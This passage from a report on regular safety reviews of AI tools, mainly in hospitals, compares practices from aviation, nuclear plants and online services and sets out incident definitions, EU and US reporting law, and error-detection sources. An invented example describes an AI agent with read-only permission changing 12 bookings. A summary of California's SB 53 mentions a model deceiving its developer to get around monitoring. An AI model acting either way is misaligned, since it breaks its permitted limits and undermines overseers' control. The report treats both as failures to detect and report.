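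Once the committee has accepted a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who filed it. The company cannot use the report to start or support disciplinary action either, and this usually holds even if the committee rejects the report. The main exception is a report excluded for one of the serious reasons, such as crime or falsification. An accepted report loses that status if the employee doesn't complete retraining the committee asks for.

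The company can still punish an employee using evidence it found independently. The rules also give colleagues a reason to come forward. If a pilot's report reveals a possible violation by the co-pilot, the committee may invite the co-pilot to report too. If a co-pilot covered by the programme doesn't respond in time, the case goes to the FAA for investigation.

The committee can require an employee to retrain as a condition of protection, but it can only recommend that the company change a manual or a schedule. The company may decline, in which case the programme manager records the reason. Once a year, the committee checks whether past corrections have worked and whether a later change has undone them.

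The FAA says much of the information would otherwise be unobtainable. This is plausible, since often only the crew knows about a mistake. But the circular contains no figures on accidents before and after airlines joined, so the case for the programme rests mainly on the incentives it creates.

Doctors who use AI have a similar incentive to stay silent. A doctor who signs a note is responsible for any false statement in it, even if the AI wrote it. A hospital could promise not to discipline her for reporting the error, but it cannot make that promise on behalf of the body that licenses her. The airline programme offers stronger protection because the regulator has joined the agreement.

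The airline program's exclusions would be hard for a hospital to copy. Suppose a nurse pastes patient data into a chatbot that the hospital has banned, and then notices a dangerous answer. Under the airline rules, her use of the chatbot would probably count as an intentional violation, so she would have little reason to report the answer. The hospital might then never learn that staff use the chatbot. It would have to decide whether enforcing the ban matters more than receiving such reports.

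### Online services: weekly reviews and blameless postmortems

Google's engineers describe their weekly production meeting in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The team that keeps a service running meets for 30 to 60 minutes, usually with some of the service's developers. Every member of the team has to attend, and members take turns as chair.

The meeting begins with planned changes to the service. Google's engineers estimate that changes to live systems cause about 70% of outages. The team then looks at the service's performance figures, recent outages and the alerts that called in an engineer. Next, it discusses problems that did not set off such an alert, including those that should have. Identifying these missed alerts would be useful for AI, because each problem that a person happened to notice could lead to an improvement in the automatic monitoring. The team ends the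 meeting by checking on earlier tasks.

After a significant failure, the team also writes a postmortem, a document that records what happened, what harm it did, what caused it and what the team will change. Google's teams agree beforehand which events require one. Typical triggers are lost data, a long outage, or a failure that a person had to find because monitoring missed it. The postmortem is blameless, meaning the team assumes everyone acted in good faith on the information they had. If a command deleted the wrong files, for example, the team asks why it was so easy to enter instead of dwelling on who entered it. The book traces this approach to health care and aviation.

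Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, holds a weekly operations review that covers many services. According to its own engineering articles, engineers and senior managers go through performance charts and recent failures. There isn't time for every team to present, so a wheel picks one at random to explain its charts to the others. Since any team might be picked, each has a reason to study its charts before the meeting. Teams also write up serious failures in a "correction of error", which closely resembles Google's postmortem.

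These are the companies' own descriptions of what they do. They don't compare these services with similar ones that lack such meetings, so nobody can tell from them how many outages the meetings prevent.

A weekly meeting is enough for these companies because automatic checks alert an engineer to an outage within minutes. These checks work well when a server stops responding or slows down, but less well when an AI tool responds on time with a false sentence, because the server's figures look normal. A hospital that copied the weekly schedule without an equally good alarm for wrong content could leave errors unnoticed for days.

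| | Nuclear screening committee | Airline event review committee | Weekly review of online services | Hospital huddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Weekly at many plants, daily at some | Each programme decides | Weekly | Usually daily |
| Who attends | Specialists from several departments, with a senior chair | One representative each from management, employees and the FAA | Google: the team that runs the service, and some developers. Amazon: engineers and senior managers | Clinical, administrative and often IT staff |
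| What triggers an item | A condition report, or an event at another plant | An employee's voluntary report | A planned change, an alert, an outage or an unusual figure | Anything that someone present raises |
| Who can order action | The committee assigns the work, and may approve the plan | The committee for individual employees, the company for its own procedures | The teams responsible for the services | Leaders who attend, within their own areas |
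| Protection for reporters | No-blame policy for honest mistakes, and anonymous reports at some plants | Written agreement that limits punishment by the FAA and the company | Company policy of blameless postmortems | Depends on the hospital |

The hospital huddle has to cover several tasks that the other fields handle separately. Online services detect problems with alarms and explain them in postmortems, and nuclear plants sort their reports before the committee meets. A 15-minute review of AI tools will probably work better if someone has already checked the alarms and sorted the reports.

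### Whether these practices would work for AI

Sceptics doubt that such practices will transfer to AI systems. They argue that aviation and medicine are well understood; engineers know how a wing fails, for example, so they can write a checklist and expect it to help. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might fail, and a routine designed for a different kind of problem may catch very little. Staff would still attend the meeting because management expects it, and the organisation would believe itself safer than it is. Staff might also get used to strange behaviour that had not yet caused an accident, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger.

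Reviews can become an empty routine even where people understand the technology well. Gahan (2023), in *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, describes a research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that had to rebuild its reporting programme after an incident. The old programme was ineffective and poorly implemented, so staff had come to see it as "at best, a paperwork exercise". Gahan adds that research reactors lack the resources for a programme on the scale of a power plant's. His account supports the sceptics' warning about borrowed routines but not their explanation of it, since reactor physics was not the difficulty. A small clinic that copied a large hospital's AI review could have the same trouble.

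Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the premise that AI is too new for existing safety methods. The AUC in the title is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They find that disasters such as Chernobyl, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes often had organisational causes, such as constant haste, hidden bad news and incentives that rewarded speed. An AI company or a hospital can have the same faults whatever technology it uses. Because all the cases are failures, they cannot show how often organisations with these faults avoid disaster. The argument also doesn't answer the sceptics' practical question of how even a well-run organisation would recognise a wrong output.

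In the same paper, Kroll and colleagues warn that an organisation cannot install a safety culture like an operating system, a comparison they borrow from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate, and it develops out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. A junior employee may have permission to object, but the objection will change little unless the organisation has already accepted that it may have to take a loss. A hospital can easily copy the agenda of a huddle, but its staff will learn more about its safety culture from what happens the first time a nurse's report would require the hospital to switch off a tool that saves every doctor an hour a day.

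Supporters of near-miss reporting have a narrower reply to the sceptics, which is that reporting should be possible even in a field that people understand poorly. Someone who writes a checklist has to know in advance which steps matter, but someone who reports a near miss only has to notice that something went wrong or almost did. Reporting may also be how people come to understand the field.

One of the IAEA's cases supports this. A worker was cleaning a battery with a tissue soaked in white spirit when a cell exploded. He was unhurt and reported it at once. Tests later showed that rubbing the battery this way could produce a static charge of 12,000 volts. The plant's experts had not known this, so they could not have put it on a checklist. After the report, they added a warning to the cleaning procedure. The Texas huddle likewise collected many software problems whose causes were unclear.

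Davis-Besse shows the limit of the reply. Staff there noticed and reported the deposits without understanding them. The trouble began when someone had to judge how serious the deposits were, which required understanding what the acid was doing. Screening a problem can therefore require much more understanding than reporting it. The sceptics are partly right, since the people who screen AI errors will often have no reliable theory of why a model made them.

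They can partly make up for this by rating an error according to the harm it could do, without waiting for an explanation. They can also test an explanation before they close a report. For example, if the technology owner thinks Monday's update made the note-writer list old drugs, someone should check notes from the week before. If the error appears there too, the update cannot be the whole cause. At Davis-Besse, a similar check would have been to ask why the deposits kept growing after the joints had mostly stopped leaking. This kind of check may be harder with a language model, which can give different answers to the same request, so staff may need to repeat the request many times.

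The sceptics' case is also stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A hospital can check sepsis alerts against a fairly clear standard, because it can later find out which patients had sepsis. A doctor can compare a drafted note with what she remembers of the visit. Open-ended work may have no such standard, and then even near-miss reporting fails. If a manager asks an AI system to summarise 40 reports that nobody in the office has read, and the summary leaves out a warning, she won't report the omission because she doesn't know the warning existed.

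## What counts as an incident, a near miss or a delay

Two people who notice the same AI error may disagree about whether to report it. If an AI note-writer invents an allergy and the doctor deletes it before signing, one doctor would call this a near miss and mention it at the huddle, while another would call it ordinary editing and say nothing. A written threshold settles the question beforehand by stating, in a few sentences, what people should bring to the meeting.

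Counts also depend on the threshold for recording an error. Suppose two clinics each sign 1,000 AI-drafted notes a month, and doctors at each clinic correct 40 wrong statements before signing and miss three. If one clinic counts every wrong statement and the other counts only those in signed notes, their totals are 43 and 3. The first clinic looks 14 times worse, although the tool performs identically in both. If it later adopts the other clinic's rule, its count will fall by 93% even if the tool hasn't improved.

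Health care reporting systems have defined incidents inconsistently for decades. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) found many different definitions across US state reporting systems, most of which had developed independently, and argued that researchers could not combine the data without standard ones. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, warned state hospital inspectors in its letter *AHRQ Common Formats* (2013) that hospitals fail to identify adverse events partly because their reporting systems vary widely in what they count and how they define it. *Development and Usability Testing of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, by Bradford, Shahid and colleagues, describes the same difficulty with diagnostic errors. Of these examples, diagnostic errors are probably the closest to AI errors, because people often disagree about whether a judgement was wrong.

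### The main definitions

AHRQ's standard definitions for American hospitals divide patient safety concerns into three kinds. An incident is an event that reached the patient, whether or not it caused harm. A near miss is an event that did not reach the patient. An unsafe condition is a circumstance that makes an event more likely.

Under these definitions, a wrong dose is a near miss if the pharmacist stops it and an incident if the patient swallows it, even without ill effect. Some cases are less clear. In an example from IHI's *Patient Safety Definitions*, a nurse hands a patient the wrong drug, and the patient notices the mistake and refuses it. IHI calls this an incident, but someone using AHRQ's definitions could argue that it was a near miss, because the patient never took the drug.

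The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in May 2024, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the event is only potentially harmful, it is an AI hazard.

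The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, also issued guidance on AI for American hospitals in 2025. As Joyce and colleagues summarise it, patient safety events include unsafe recommendations, failing or worsening performance, and near misses. This wording is useful because it covers gradual decline, in which no single output stands out. It doesn't separate events that harmed someone from those that didn't.

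A regular review of AI systems needs definitions that work outside hospitals too and that keep yesterday's narrow escape apart from tomorrow's risk:

- **Incident:** an event in which an AI system contributed to harm.
- **Near miss:** an event that could have caused harm but didn't.
- **Hazard:** a condition that makes an incident more likely, though no event has yet occurred.

| What happened | AHRQ | OECD | Regular review |
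|---|---|---|---|
| Someone came to harm | Incident | AI incident | Incident |
| The error reached someone but did no harm | Incident | AI hazard | Near miss |
| Someone caught the error first | Near miss | AI hazard | Near miss |
| Nothing has happened yet, but the risk is higher | Unsafe condition | AI hazard | Hazard |

A hospital that already reports under AHRQ's definitions should keep them for its incident reports and note in the huddle log whether each event caused harm. Otherwise its AI figures won't match its other figures.

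For AI, harm is a better dividing line between incidents and near misses than whether the error reached the patient, because many AI errors never involve a patient and most reach somebody, even if only as text on a screen. But harm may take weeks to appear. An error logged as a near miss may turn out to be an incident when the patient returns, so the log should show when each error was classified and allow the classification to be changed.

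An AI system can have "contributed" to an event without being its main cause. For legal purposes, the European Commission proposes asking whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the system's failure. People at a 15-minute meeting usually can't answer that, so a plausible connection to the system should be enough for them to mention the event. Mui and colleagues also accept uncertain but plausible cases for their longer case reviews.

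### Service delay and response delay

A service delay occurs when an AI system's output, alert or task arrives late or stalls. A response delay is the time the organisation takes to detect, contain or disclose a failure, measured from when the failure starts. For example, a sepsis alert that arrives three hours late is a service delay. If the hospital takes four days to notice the late alerts, those four days are part of the response delay.

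Each tool needs its own time limit before anyone can call its output late. A sepsis alert might be late after 15 minutes, while a draft of a routine letter could take until the end of the day. The people who depend on the output should set the limit, because the vendor's usual processing time may be too slow for their work.

The technology owner should separately count tasks that have passed their time limit, including those still open, because an average completion time can leave out stalled tasks. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, handles 100 referrals. It finishes 95 in about two minutes each and never finishes the other five. If the software averages only completed tasks, it will report about two minutes, even though five patients have no referral.

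A service delay may also be an incident, a near miss or a hazard, and staff can record it both as a delay and as one of these. For example, a late sepsis alert is an incident if treatment started late and the patient got worse, and a near miss if a nurse had already recognised the sepsis.

Response delay is more useful when staff break it into intervals, which requires them to record five moments:

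- **Onset:** the system starts to fail, whether or not anyone knows.
- **Detection:** a person or an automatic check first recognises that something is wrong.
- **Escalation:** the problem reaches someone with the authority or expertise to act.
- **Containment:** the failure can no longer do new harm, even if nobody has found the cause.
- **Disclosure:** people outside the team that runs the system, such as patients, the vendor, a regulator or the public, learn of the failure.

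Suppose an update at 2 a.m. on Monday stops the sepsis alert on two wards. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday the technology owner sees that there are too few alerts, and at 8:40 she reaches the medical director. By 10 a.m. nurses on both wards are checking every patient by hand. The hospital informs the affected patients at 4 p.m. on Thursday.

| Interval | In this example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to detection | 30 hours | How well monitoring and reporting find failures |
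| Detection to escalation | 40 minutes | Whether staff know whom to call, and are willing to |
| Escalation to containment | 1 hour 20 minutes | Whether the person they call can stop the harm |
| Containment to disclosure | 54 hours | How soon the organisation informs those affected |

The hospital took 32 hours to contain the failure, including 30 hours to detect it. Reviewers need the detection time as well as the total to see which changes could have shortened the delay. Training staff to escalate faster could have saved at most 40 minutes, whereas an automatic check for missing alerts could have saved more than a day.

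The intervals are harder to measure than the example suggests. Nobody observes the onset of a silent failure, so the technology owner has to reconstruct it from logs, and sometimes she can give only an earliest and a latest possible time. Disclosure may also come before containment, for example when a hospital warns patients about a fault it cannot yet stop. The log should therefore record the five times rather than the intervals between them, with a separate disclosure time for each group the hospital informs.

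### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must report every serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened.

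A serious incident under Article 3 is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not count as serious incidents, because the harm must already have happened. The Commission's draft guidance confirms that providers do not have to report incidents that are not serious. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, all of which would be useful to a regular review.

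The draft interprets some parts of the definition broadly. Serious harm to health includes a longer hospital stay, or treatment needed to prevent lasting injury. An indirect cause is enough, as when a system rates a patient as low risk and the doctor then overlooks a condition she would otherwise have found. The draft is narrower on fundamental rights, where a breach is reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. It also excludes harm that results from a user's unexpected error.

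*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the reporting deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which affects people in several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

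These time limits start when the provider learns of the failure. If a system fails unnoticed for 90 days and the provider reports it 14 days after learning of it, the report is on time, even though the authorities hear of the failure 104 days after it began. Meeting the legal deadline therefore doesn't show that the provider detected the failure quickly.

If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to patients falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whose definition of a serious incident includes events that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health. That regulation therefore covers some near misses with a sepsis alert.

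Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses an AI system is a deployer, and the main reporting duty falls on the provider. But according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft guidance passes the provider's duties to the deployer if the provider cannot be reached or does not answer within 24 hours. A hospital therefore needs a vendor contact who answers at weekends.

### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the dates

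Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 73, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Because the duty to report covers only high-risk systems, Article 73 will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

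A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from the duty until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors and regulators may well disagree about which updates to a language model are significant.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI. The office will also supervise AI within very large online platforms and search engines, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. National authorities remain responsible for AI in medical devices, unless it is part of such a platform.

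### Rules for the developers of general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the developers' obligations since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), and some of the requests concerned how developers monitor their models after release.

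A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A stolen model may not have harmed anyone yet, so the breach category comes closer to covering near misses than Article 73 does.

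California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The one incident that requires no such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

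New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely in its amended form but allows only 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | Latest date for the report | Near misses | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
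| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed it | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Some security breaches | Now |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Some deception by a model | Now |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | Similar to California | From January 2027 |

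Cybersecurity law comes closer to covering near misses than the AI Act does. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that, since 11 September, manufacturers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product, and a full notification within 72 hours. Another EU law, on the security of essential services, covers events that are merely "capable of causing" severe disruption. The AI Act's definition excludes near misses, but legislators could have included them with similar wording.

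### Why the meeting needs a lower threshold than the law

An organisation should set a low threshold for what people bring to the regular review and use the high legal threshold for what it reports to the authorities. The European Commission gives the main reason for the high threshold, which is that authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that require no action from them. A regulator can do little about one wrong drug name in a clinic's notes, but the clinic can correct it the same morning and check other patients' notes for the same error.

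The threshold is low because near misses are more common than harm, as Joyce and colleagues point out, so they give people more chances to find a weakness before it hurts anyone. Suppose pharmacists catch 49 out of every 50 wrong doses that an AI tool suggests. A hospital that discusses only the wrong doses that reach patients will hear about one error in 50. If it also discusses the ones pharmacists catch, it will probably learn of the problem much earlier.

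A low threshold for the meeting could read as follows:

> Tell the meeting if an AI system may have contributed to harm, if it did something that could have caused harm, if something has made harm more likely, or if an output missed its time limit. If you are unsure, tell us anyway.

The usual objection is that such a rule will overload the meeting, and the arithmetic supports this. If doctors sign 600 AI-drafted notes a day and make a correction that might matter in 5% of them, they will have 30 events to report. At half a minute each, these would fill the 15-minute meeting.

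But the meeting doesn't have to discuss every reported event if someone sorts the reports beforehand, as nuclear plants do. That person could select the errors that might have seriously harmed someone, along with any kinds of error that are new or becoming more frequent. The chair would give only a count of the rest, such as "25 wrong dates, about as many as usual", which takes a few seconds and still lets people notice a rise.

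The objection still partly holds. Someone has to sort the reports every day, which a small clinic may not have the time to do, and that person may misjudge a report and put a serious error among the routine ones. No study has established which threshold works best for AI.

If there are still too many reports, the organisation can raise the threshold for one named kind of error. It should put this exception in writing, with an end date, and keep counting the errors automatically if it can. Without a written exception, staff may raise the threshold informally, and nobody will know when they did.

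Someone should compare each new incident with the legal definition on the same day, because under Article 73 the deadline can run from the moment the organisation using the system becomes aware of a serious incident. A nurse's remark at the huddle might therefore start the deadline period. A provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The Commission's draft includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. A hospital that wants to contain a failure quickly should usually switch the tool off and save the logs before the vendor repairs anything.

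### Eight invented events

The table classifies eight invented events under the definitions for a regular review and under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as the Commission's draft interprets it.

| Event | Regular review | Serious incident under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A sepsis alert arrives three hours late. Treatment starts late, and the patient spends two extra days in hospital. | Incident and service delay | Yes, because a longer hospital stay counts as serious harm |
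| A sepsis alert arrives three hours late, but a nurse has already started treatment. | Near miss and service delay | No, because there was no harm |
| An AI note-writer lists ten times the correct dose, and a pharmacist stops the order. | Near miss | No, because there was no harm |
| The same wrong dose reaches a patient, who takes it without ill effect. | Near miss (an incident under AHRQ's definition) | No, because there was no harm |
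| An AI agent with permission only to read the appointment list changes 12 bookings. A clerk restores them before anyone misses a visit. | Near miss | No, although it is a malfunction |
| The technology owner finds that records from other clinics arrive without dosing schedules. No AI output has been wrong so far. | Hazard | No, because nothing has happened yet |
| A hospital's recruitment system rejects qualified applicants of one ethnicity for six months. | Incident | Yes, as a breach of fundamental rights |
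| An AI system that controls the power supply cuts off a district for 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt, and nothing is damaged. | Incident | No, because the disruption was not irreversible |

All eight belong at a regular review, but only two meet the legal definition. One of those, the sepsis alert, may not lead to a report under Article 73, because it is likely to be a medical device and the manufacturer would then report the harm under the device law. The recruitment system is the clearest case for an Article 73 report, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

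This is also the event a clinical huddle is least likely to hear about, because the rejected applicants do not know why they failed and the human resources staff who use the system may never attend. Only comparing the results by ethnicity would reveal the pattern.

The meeting should rate the agent's 12 changed bookings by what could have happened, as staff at a nuclear plant would. The agent did something that its permissions should have prevented, and the same gap might let it cancel an operation. The event is easy to underrate because the clerk corrected the bookings within a day, and if she thinks of them as a scheduling mix-up, she may not report them at all.

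## Finding the problems to bring to the meeting

People at a meeting can discuss only the problems someone has noticed, and AI errors are often harder to notice than the software problems that staff brought to the Texas huddle. A hospital therefore needs several sources of information, because each leaves out some problems that may show up in another.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
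|---|---|---|
| Performance and drift measures | A stopped tool, late or missing data, a gradual loss of accuracy | Rare errors, and errors in small groups of patients |
| User flags | What went wrong in one case, in the user's own words | Errors that users overlook, or correct without comment |
| Overrides and workarounds | Outputs that staff refuse or replace | Wrong outputs that staff accept |
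| Complaints | Problems that patients notice | Errors by tools that patients never see |
| Sampled outputs | Fairly common errors that nobody reported | Rare errors |
| Action logs of AI agents | What an agent did, and when | Whether the action made sense |

### Errors in one case and patterns across cases

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist reading a scan can compare the tool's marks with the image. If the tool has marked a harmless calcification as blood, she overrides it, and the patient is not harmed.

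A single scan cannot show whether the tool makes the same mistake more often on one scanner or in one group of patients. In the framework, senior radiologists and safety staff look for such patterns every week or month, and after an incident or update. They compare alert rates, overrides, IT tickets and processing times across many cases. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four uses of AI, including this one, but did not measure whether it reduces errors.

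*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that its own staff developed. One of them outlines arteries in the head and neck, and during 2024 it failed more and more often to produce any result. Specialists reported the failures in separate tickets, and each case looked unique. At the yearly review, the team put the cases together and found that many involved scans from a new type of CT scanner, whose images were often too large or too finely sliced for the algorithm. The team then stopped sending such images to the algorithm.

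Until then, the specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch whenever the algorithm failed. The median case took 44 minutes without the algorithm's outline and 19 with it. A regular review might have found the pattern months earlier if someone had brought a list of the open tickets that named the scanner for each.

### Performance and drift measures

The simplest measure is how often a tool runs. Mayo's algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total, and staff receive a weekly email with the count for each. The count fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, technologists had changed the description attached to certain brain scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. The algorithm produced no error message because it never received a scan. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

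A run count doesn't show whether the output was right or whether anyone used it. To measure accuracy, a hospital has to compare outputs with what later happened to the patients, which takes time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large health organisation for 18 to 24 months. Staff needed 3 to 14 days to establish whether a patient had developed sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm the diagnoses that another system helped to make.

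Kopanitsa measured two aspects of accuracy. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who get worse above those who don't. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should get worse. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| Deterioration warning system | Before use | First six months | Afterwards |
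|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

A hospital that tracked only discrimination would have seen almost no change in the first six months. But many hospitals set alerts to go off above a fixed risk, so poor calibration can produce too many or too few alerts even when the model still ranks patients by risk well.

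Missing input data was associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and late data was associated with it in three. A hospital can count missing and late data on the same day, without waiting for diagnoses, so both are good candidates for a daily meeting. However, the study shows only an association, in a single organisation. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that were retrained or adjusted during the study, so the results provide little evidence about what happens after a vendor's update.

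Averages can hide a problem in a small group, as *TRIAGE* warns. Suppose a tool misses 10% of sepsis cases, and then a fault raises the miss rate to 30% for a group that makes up 5% of the cases. The overall rate rises only to 11%, which looks like ordinary variation.

Hospitals cannot assume that vendors will monitor their AI tools. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

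### Flags, overrides and complaints

Users can describe an error that no chart would show, but few do. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent from inside an AI note-writer between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 visits, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, while one sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total.

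The comments were still useful. After the researchers removed those unrelated to safety, 72 of the remaining 390 concerned medication problems, such as wrong doses or misspelt drug names. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. A huddle that looked only at the counts might have concluded that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine.

Doctors may fix an error in a note without reporting it, so a note that draws no comment may still have been wrong. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes and found that 19 of them (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. That is more than five times the share of visits that drew any comment in the study by Dai and colleagues. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because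 the doctors in the pilot were volunteers who had agreed to look for errors.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes less effort than a comment, but response rates vary widely. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of a chatbot inside an academic hospital's record system rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Nurses rated far more readily than residents, who used the system often but gave little feedback. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians rated 12.5% of responses. Users may also reject a correct answer because they dislike its style.

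Trends in comments need similar care. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments on a tool that drafts notes. Some users reported that it confused the patient's words with those of the doctor or a relative, and engineers changed its instructions to distinguish between speakers. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30% in December. The changes probably helped, but these percentages don't show what share of notes contained errors, and users who had given up on the tool would also have stopped reporting them.

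Software can record overrides without anyone filling in a form, but the reason for an override is often unclear. Mayo's radiologists can reject the output of four algorithms with one click, and they often do so because the scan was too noisy. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because doctors who have stopped checking the output will not override it. In the two systems where Kopanitsa had such records, overrides and acknowledgements of alerts had little connection with the loss of calibration.

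Workarounds may not appear in any log. If a nurse no longer trusts a tool and does the task by hand, the software may record only that she didn't open it. The chair can ask, "What did you do yourself yesterday that the tool should have done?" Longer working times, like those of Mayo's specialists, are another clue that staff are working around a tool.

Complaints from patients are the weakest of these sources. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compares user reviews of 1,000 popular medical chatbots with automatic scores for false statements. The correlations were all between -0.05 and 0.08, so chatbots that made more false statements got about the same reviews as the others. The scores may be imprecise, but patients also often have no way to judge medical advice.

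### Silent failures

A silent failure gives no sign to the people who could report it, sometimes because the output looks normal. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a note-writer that replaced the stomach drug pantoprazole with the Dutch word for "plant care", which any reader would notice. The same tool wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about past cancer treatment. The clinic caught this error too, but the sentence would look normal in a medical note, and a hurried doctor could easily sign it.

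Doctors miss many such errors. At the event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health described simulations in which doctors received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it.

Even users who notice a problem may not connect it with AI, which is why Ratwani called the AI option on MedStar's incident form "a weak solution". A hospital could make the connection automatically if it stored the name and version of any AI tool that contributed to a note or order with that record. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools repeatedly. If the testers know the right answers in advance, they can find errors that users overlook, but only in the kinds of cases they thought to include.

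Patients are the least able to notice problems. A patient whose sepsis alert never went off has no reason to think that software was involved in her care. Doctors may not notice problems either if a hospital lets AI write reports on its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a system that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check such work by comparing one reader's report with another's, but this system would leave no human report to compare. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal.

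### What a random sample can find

Random sampling can find errors that nobody suspects. Suppose an AI note-writer makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 notes, and a pharmacist reads 50 random notes a day. The chance that all 50 are free of such errors is 0.999^50, or about 95%, so she has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one that day. Over 20 days she reads 1,000 notes, and the chance rises to 63%.

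If a fraction *p* of outputs is wrong and someone reads *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

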